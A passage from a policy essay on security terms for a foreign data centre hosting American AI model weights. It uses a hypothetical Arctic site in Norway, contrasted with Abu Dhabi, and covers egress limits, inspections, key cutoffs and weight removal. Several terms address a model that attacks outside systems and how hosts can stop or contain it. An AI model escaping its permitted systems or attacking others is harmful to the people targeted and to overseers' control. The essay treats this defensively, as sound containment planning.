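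The egress limit is little help here, because an attack requires sending out much less data than stealing a model does. If an AI agent sends 50 tokens a second while it attacks, a connection of 1 megabit per second is enough for nearly 1,200 agents.

The developer should therefore accept these terms:

- It runs no hacking tests at the site, and no models with reduced safeguards.
- Machines at the site can connect only to addresses on an approved list. Customers' agents often need the open web, so their traffic goes out through the developer's servers in the home state, where the developer can watch it and cut it off.
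- It tells the host within an hour if a model does anything outside its permitted systems.
- A named host official can order it to stop a model that appears to be attacking someone, and it has ten minutes to comply. This power should not depend on the developer noticing the attack first, since OpenAI missed the warning signs in its own case.
- It pays for damage in the host country without the victim having to prove negligence.

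The second term is easy to check. Once a month, somebody inside the site tries every route they can think of to reach an outside server that is not on the list. If any connection succeeds, the site fails the check.

A careless official could shut down a service with millions of users because of a false alarm, so the order should lapse after 24 hours unless a judge or a senior minister confirms it.

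### What the home state owes

The home state is usually better placed than the host to learn that someone plans to steal an American model. It should pass specific warnings to a named officer at the host's security service within 24 hours, in a form that the officer can show to the site manager and the operator is allowed to act on.

The agreement should also provide help with defence, and the help needed depends on the host. Norway is in NATO, so an armed attack on its territory would concern the whole alliance, but a fire under a pylon probably would not. More useful help for Norway would be specialists to examine hacked machines within 48 hours, drone detectors and perhaps a spare transformer. The UAE has no such alliance. According to the Federal Register, it is a Major Defense Partner of the United States, which makes military cooperation easier but does not oblige Washington to defend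 a data centre. Abu Dhabi would have to negotiate that commitment separately.

After the export order of June 2026, the host will also want notice before the US government cuts off the host's citizens from a model that the host's police are protecting. It could reasonably ask for thirty days, with an exception for emergencies. The US government may well refuse, and the host should then ask for a lower bill or the right to stop guarding the model.

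### Checking and enforcing the agreement

A joint team should carry out inspections, rather than the operator or either government alone. It could have two people from the host's security authority, two from the home state's and two from a private firm that all parties accept. The host's inspectors care most about whether the models are contained, and the home state's care most about who has been near the weights, so together they should check both. In Abu Dhabi, the Emirati members could hardly be independent of G42, so the American members would need a right to enter without G42's consent.

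Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, stress that physical access can often replace verification technology that isn't ready yet. Inspectors can count chips, install cameras and interview staff. They consider interviews and whistleblower programmes likely to be effective for verifying a wide range of claims. They assume a powerful state is trying to cheat a rival, so most of their methods should be strong enough for Norway, although a host country's secret service might be just as determined.

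Scher and Thiergart describe a method that could show that a site licensed to serve customers is not secretly training models. The operator divides the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A group can then serve customers but can't take part efficiently in a large training run spread over many groups. A site with 30,000 chips would have about 234 groups, and inspectors would check the hardware limits on a random sample of them without seeing any code. The method works best against conventional training. In some newer training, a model largely attempts tasks and learns from the results, and those attempts could run on such groups. Scher and Thiergart mostly leave that kind of training aside.

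#### Intrusion tests and exercises

Passing one intrusion test a year proves little about a site's security. If a good team would get in 30 percent of the time, it would still have a 34 percent chance of failing three times in a row, but only a 3 percent chance of failing ten times in a row. Frequent small attempts, such as a borrowed badge in March and a fake delivery in April, are therefore more informative than one large raid. The testers should not work for anyone whose bonus depends on the result.

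The joint exercise should rehearse a different harm each year, such as a technician copying an encryption key, a corrupt software update, or a fire that cuts the power. Each exercise should start with a telephone call in the middle of the night, because many plans fail when nobody knows whom to call. The key server in the home state should stop issuing keys within five minutes of the call.

#### When the weights have to leave

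Removing weights is much easier than removing chips. The developer stops supplying the decryption keys, orders the running chips to clear their memory and deletes the encrypted file. The data centre can still run older or open-weight models, so most of the local jobs remain. A threat to remove the weights is therefore more believable than a threat to close the site.

| What happens | Consequence | Who can order it |
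|---|---|---|
| A drive goes missing, or an official enters the server hall without an escort | Keys stop at once and stay off until a joint inspection | Developer or home state |
| The host or the operator refuses to admit inspectors | Keys stop after 24 hours | Developer or home state |
| The site fails two response drills in a row | 30 days to fix the problem, then only older or open-weight models | Inspectors |
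| The operator or the landlord is about to get a new owner | The weights leave before the sale, unless both governments approve the buyer | Either government |
| A model attacks outside systems | The developer stops it within ten minutes | Host state |
| The host no longer wants the weights | Removal within 30 days, or immediately in an emergency | Host state |

The home state needs its own power to cut off the keys, because a developer that earns tens of millions of dollars a month from a site will be tempted to accept an innocent explanation for a missing drive. Arbitrators can decide afterwards who owes whom money, but no party should be able to delay the cutoff by asking for arbitration. Under the January 2025 rule, a company that broke the terms could lose its approval in one country or worldwide. A hosting agreement could add this harsher penalty for serious violations.

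### The draft applied to an Arctic port

Suppose a data centre opens in 2027 in a Norwegian port north of the Arctic Circle. It has 230 megawatts of power, 30,000 chips, 120 permanent staff and a foreign operator, and it will run a released American AI model for customers. The example is based on Narvik, for which ITPro gives similar power and chip figures, but the judgements below do not describe what Nscale or Microsoft has arranged there.

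| Obligation | Could Norway meet it now? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Designation | Probably | A decision by a ministry, including a finding on secrecy |
| Armed response | No | A guaranteed time, and a special unit nearby |
| Airspace | Partly | Equipment, and standing authority to stop drones |
| Clearance capacity | No | More case officers; the operator can't even apply before designation |
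| Power repair | Yes, for 2 megawatts | A written plan from the grid company |
| Notice | Partly | A duty on the state to warn the developer |
| Limits on state access | No | An agreement, and probably the consent of parliament |
| Inspection | Partly | A right of entry for the foreign inspectors |

Norwegian police aim to reach most emergencies in a town of this size in just under 20 minutes, which is close to the 15 minutes in the draft. But the first patrol might be only two officers, and the national counter-terrorism unit is based near Oslo, about 1,000 kilometres away. A permanent post beside the site would solve the first problem, and the police could ask the armed forces for help with the second. The fighter jets that Norway keeps on alert at Evenes, about 30 kilometres from Narvik, would not help against intruders on the ground.

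Forty clearance cases a month would use about half of the Norwegian authority's current capacity for access cases, so other employers would wait longer unless the authority added staff.

The grid is harder to judge. Water Power Magazine lists limited grid export capacity among the reasons for choosing Narvik, since power that can't easily leave the region is cheap. Local hydropower should help if lines farther south fail. But having few lines also limits how much power the region can import, and the planned 290-megawatt expansion would more than double the load.

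The schedule may matter more than any single row. If the developer applied in January 2027 and the ministry decided by June, the permanent staff might have their clearances by December. If the agreement limited police powers, parliament would need to approve it, which could take just as long. Frontier weights could then arrive in early 2028 at the earliest. Until then, the site could earn money with older and open-weight models, which is a good reason for the agreement to let the building open before the frontier weights arrive.

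Abu Dhabi would get nearly the opposite result. It could probably provide soldiers, air defence and a power line faster than Norway, but it would struggle to offer a believable limit on state access or an inspector free to criticise G42. Norway could fix most of its gaps with money and a year or two of work, but it is hard to see how spending would fix Abu Dhabi's.

### Objections

The agreement would let foreign inspectors into a Norwegian building and restrict Norwegian police there, for the benefit of a private company. Some Norwegians will reasonably see this as a loss of sovereignty. Norway already lets American forces use parts of several bases, including Evenes, under a 2021 defence agreement, but those forces help to defend the country. The best reply is to keep the concession small. The police can still enter with a warrant, and Norway can have the weights removed or stop a dangerous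 model. Norway mainly gives up a right to copy the weights, which it has no good reason to want. However, the home state keeps a right to switch the model off, and that will feel unequal however the agreement is drafted.

The developer's fee can cover the salaries of fifty police officers in a small Arctic town, but there are few officers to spare. If the state recruits them from neighbouring districts, people there will wait longer for help. The agreement could require newly trained officers instead, but the data centre would then open later.

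It is harder to reassure the town itself. An enemy can infer from a site's protection that it is valuable, and soldiers around it make it look more like a military target. Keeping the site secret wouldn't help much, since a 230-megawatt building is visible from space, and Iran had no trouble finding Stargate UAE. Hardening the buildings protects the machines more than the neighbours. A few terms in the agreement would help residents directly. The site could have its own power connection, so that an arson attack on it does not black out the town. The developer could pay for a larger fire service and serve military customers from other sites. Residents would still face a risk they would not have without the data centre. The municipality should have a vote before the ministry decides, and enough information to use it well.

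Designation also makes it easier to withhold information from the public. A journalist who asks about water use or accidents may be told that the answer is classified. The Emirati arrangement shows the risk, since outsiders still can't tell which security conditions G42 had to meet. The parties could publish the agreement, the most sensitive category of weights allowed, the yearly cost, the number of inspections and, after a delay, whether the site passed them. Guard rosters, cable routes and model names would stay secret. In Norway, a parliamentary committee whose members have security clearance could read the rest.

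The last objection is that strict terms will drive data centres to countries with looser ones, which is probably true for now. A developer that finds Norway's conditions burdensome can go to a country that offers cheap power without them, and an operator there can often get the same chips. Conditions on chips would prevent this only if the United States applied them to nearly every destination, and it has been moving away from that. Shah and Feldman also note that American regulators have fewer tools abroad than at home.

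Such conditions are better attached to the weights. Only a few companies train frontier models, and most are subject to American law wherever they rent a building. The January 2025 rule took this approach by limiting where companies could store weights. If the United States required the same tests for every foreign site that holds frontier weights, Norway would lose nothing by insisting on them. Without such a rule, a host has to hope that developers will pay 1 percent more for good protection, as some may, particularly after a theft.

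### Keeping the most capable weights at home

Even in a good agreement, the tests mostly cover what people can observe, such as how fast the police arrive and whether a visitor signed the log. They can't reliably detect a host's intelligence service working secretly with a technician. A developer may accept that risk in a country like Norway for a released model, but should not for unreleased research weights.

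Egan recommends a similar division for broader reasons. The United States would keep frontier training at home and in its closest allies, and provide less powerful computing capacity to partners around the world. She suggests Britain and Australia, which already share sensitive military technology with the United States, as trusted frontier partners. She also wants to keep working with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to stop them from overtaking the United States in computing power.

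The argument for hosting data centres abroad is that the United States may not have enough electricity. Egan warns that countries with spare energy, capital and few regulatory obstacles could build larger AI data centres than the United States has. Shah and Feldman favour secure hubs abroad, partly so that allies don't turn to Chinese providers. If developers kept everything at home, they might lose customers and time.

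A developer short of electricity could move its released models to the Arctic port in Norway and keep its research weights in the United States. Running models for customers uses a great deal of power, and each megawatt of it moved to Norway frees a megawatt at home for training. The agreement should then name released models as the most sensitive category the site may hold, and require both governments to sign again before anyone raises that limit.
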